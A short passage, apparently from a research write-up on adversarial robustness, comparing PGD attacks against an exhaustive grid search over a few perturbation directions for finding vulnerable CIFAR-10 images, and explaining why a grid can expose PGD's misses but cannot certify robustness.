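Twenty runs of PGD found nearly as many vulnerable pictures as the grid, so the grid reveals PGD's failures most clearly when PGD has few restarts or the grid covers more directions. With six directions, the grid found every vulnerable picture, while 20 runs of PGD found 83%. Six is about the practical limit, since nine positions along each direction already make 531,441 points. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the grid can show that PGD is failing but can't establish that a classifier is robust.
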